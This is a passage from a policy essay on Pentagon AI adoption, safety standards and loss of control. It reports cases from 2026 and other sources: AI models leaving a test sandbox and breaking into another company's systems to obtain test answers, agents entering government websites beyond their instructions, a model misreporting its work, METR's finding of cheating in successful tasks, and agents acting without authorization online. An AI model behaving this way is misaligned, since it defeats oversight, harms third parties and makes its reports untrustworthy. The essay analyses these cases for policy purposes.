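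In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that military automation will work as well as its supporters and critics expect. He argues that commercial AI succeeds because companies have plenty of data, repetitive tasks and a stable legal order, and that war has much less of each. He recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defense program. Parnas wrote that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use. In Vietnam, programmers could repair military software in the field, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

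Maven's history supports Lindsay on this, since its suppliers had to retrain the algorithms overnight to handle snow in Ukraine. He expected militaries to use AI mostly in settings with settled procedures, and a targeting headquarters with databases and standard forms is one, so the speed of the Iran campaign contradicts him less than it seems to.

Lindsay predicts administrative complexity that nobody can manage, rather than a machine that escapes. This would be a less dramatic way of losing control. If a recommendation passes through eight connected tools from five companies, an officer who doubts it may not know which one to correct, even if all of them are aligned.

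Khlaaf and Myers West blame the language of AI safety. In engineering, they write, "safety" means keeping a particular system from causing harm in a particular use. Society first decides how much risk to accept, and engineers then have to show that the system stays within that limit. AI companies have replaced this with broad questions about whether a model is aligned or has dangerous capabilities. They also set their own risk thresholds, often citing a race with China. An official may then mistake a company's "safety case" for one that meets military standards.

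They compare AI with aircraft. Aviation regulators certify each design for its own use rather than approving vehicles in general. A commander can therefore learn little about a model that finds targets from puzzle-solving scores. They add that talk of speculative dangers made it easier for politicians to dismiss safety as "hand-wringing", a word that Vice President Vance used in a speech.

Their criticism of general benchmarks is sound, and the Pentagon's reliance on vendors' tests supports it. But they do not show that the debate about alignment led any official to lower a military standard. Hegseth's wish for speed explains the Pentagon's decisions well enough. Amodei's refusal to let Claude run autonomous weapons also rested on a traditional safety argument, that the model was not reliable enough for that use.

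In 2025 they also treated the idea that models might act against their operators as speculation, a view that became harder to maintain a year later. CNAS gives a reason to keep studying alignment separately: a misaligned model could pass a test designed for its exact use. A military could both set a maximum error rate for each use, as engineers do, and test whether its safeguards would hold if the model were misaligned.

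The Center for a New American Security paper supports the Pentagon's urgency. It predicts that trust will replace capability as the main limit on military AI, giving the advantage to the side with systems it can rely on. The chief AI office's own glossary defines alignment by how well a model's behavior reflects human preferences or values, which gives some support to the technical reading of Hegseth's ambiguous line about "imperfect alignment".

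### What developers stopped in 2026, and what the Pentagon did

Several developers found in 2026 that their models had gone beyond what people had authorized. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had left an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems to find the answers to the test. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind. Available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not notice for about a week, until the other company described the break-in publicly. A military headquarters will usually know its model less well than the developer does, so it should not assume it would notice sooner.

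In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites. Days later it shelved a new model that had become more persistent in finishing tasks. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. According to Infostart's *Leállították az új AI bevezetését, ijesztő dolgok derültek ki* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within its scope and permissions and in telling users what work it had done. In October Anthropic reported unintended actions by Claude, some during regular use, with minimal real-world effect.

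OpenAI's conditions for resuming training include test environments strong enough to contain its models and live monitoring of what the models do, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports. The Pentagon has published no similar conditions for the models it uses, and some of its project officials could not tell auditors whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

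The Pentagon does not appear to have changed its deployments in response. About six weeks after OpenAI's July disclosure, it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which by then had 1.7 million users, Fortune reported. In September its top AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown. On October 7 it announced a trial of AI to manage classified and sensitive information, and the memo behind the trial attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In early December it was still setting new deadlines for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

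The Pentagon might not have needed to change anything. OpenAI never released the model it shelved, so the Pentagon had nothing to withdraw. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil handles unclassified work and had gone through security testing. Officials may also have acted in private. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while the companies offered ideas that would let their federal contracts continue.

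A fault that comes from training can appear in more than one of a company's models. A careful customer would have asked OpenAI whether the models it already used had undergone similar training, and would have restricted its agents until it got an answer. The Pentagon has not announced that it did either.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that the risk of a runaway AI breaking into websites and damaging systems applies to the Pentagon as much as to any other organization. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, described AI as a race that the United States must not lose. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, which relays both remarks from Politico, adds that Trump considers the fears unfounded. Even if Meink is right, a country could try to win the race by building better models while still limiting what its agents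 may do without permission.

On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that could undermine controls or human oversight, as summarized in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. The NSA is one of the agencies that Trump told to write methods for testing AI, so the definition may reach the Pentagon through those methods.

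### Objections

AI laboratories are arguably under even more pressure than defense organizations. Leading American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and their valuations depend on having visibly better models than their rivals. If their haste produces misaligned models, reforming the Pentagon would seem to help only a little.

Hurried developers can miss faults, which is a good reason to care about the AI laboratories but also makes the customer's own checks more important as a second chance to find those faults. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, found that cheating was involved in at least one in six of the tasks that the models completed successfully at its hardest level. A military that relied on developers' scores would count some of that cheating as success. The laboratories showed in 2026 that they can stop when their own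 testers object, at some commercial cost. Hegseth's January strategy, however, sets no error rate at which a project has to stop.

Skeptics also point out that commanders shun tools that don't work, because their own troops suffer when the tools fail. Plenty of evidence supports this, including the special operators who unplugged Maven's first algorithms and the aviation units that left their Shadow drones at home. Slow purchasing protects commanders further. Scharre (2026) blames rigid bureaucracies and military cultures that resist change, rather than ethical concerns, for holding back adoption, but concedes that assurance will have to catch up with the new pace.

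This objection is strongest for drones and other equipment whose failures the user can see. It does not hold for a ranked list of targets, whose errors usually stay hidden. Users would find it even harder to avoid a misaligned model, because it would look reliable. The analyst in the Chinese ship case had a tool that failed badly and apparently trusted it anyway. Daniels treats getting AI to the troops and teaching them when to trust it as separate challenges, and an adoption target only measures progress on the first.

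The last objection is that an accident is not a loss of control. The Patriot shootdowns were terrible mistakes, but nobody thinks humans permanently lost control of the missiles, and counting every error as a loss of control would make the term useless. The Eurasia Review article accepts this and distinguishes between wrong recommendations, unauthorized actions, failed attempts to intervene, and systems that no one can bring back under control. For example, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute saw agents take unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, so this was not a loss of control.

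No public military case has reached the most serious of these levels, and the known errors involving AI in targeting or intelligence are mostly wrong recommendations. But the levels are connected. The article proposes that control of an operation has failed when the responsible people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorized actions in the time the mission allows. By that test, American forces briefly lost control of a Patriot battery in 2003, although its software had no goals of its own. An order meant only to prepare the launchers made one of them fire.

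A brief failure like that becomes lasting only if the organization can't take the system out of use. The Air Force could do so with the Patriots in 2003, but it would be much harder for a headquarters that has reassigned its analysts and promised its superiors 1,000 targets a day.
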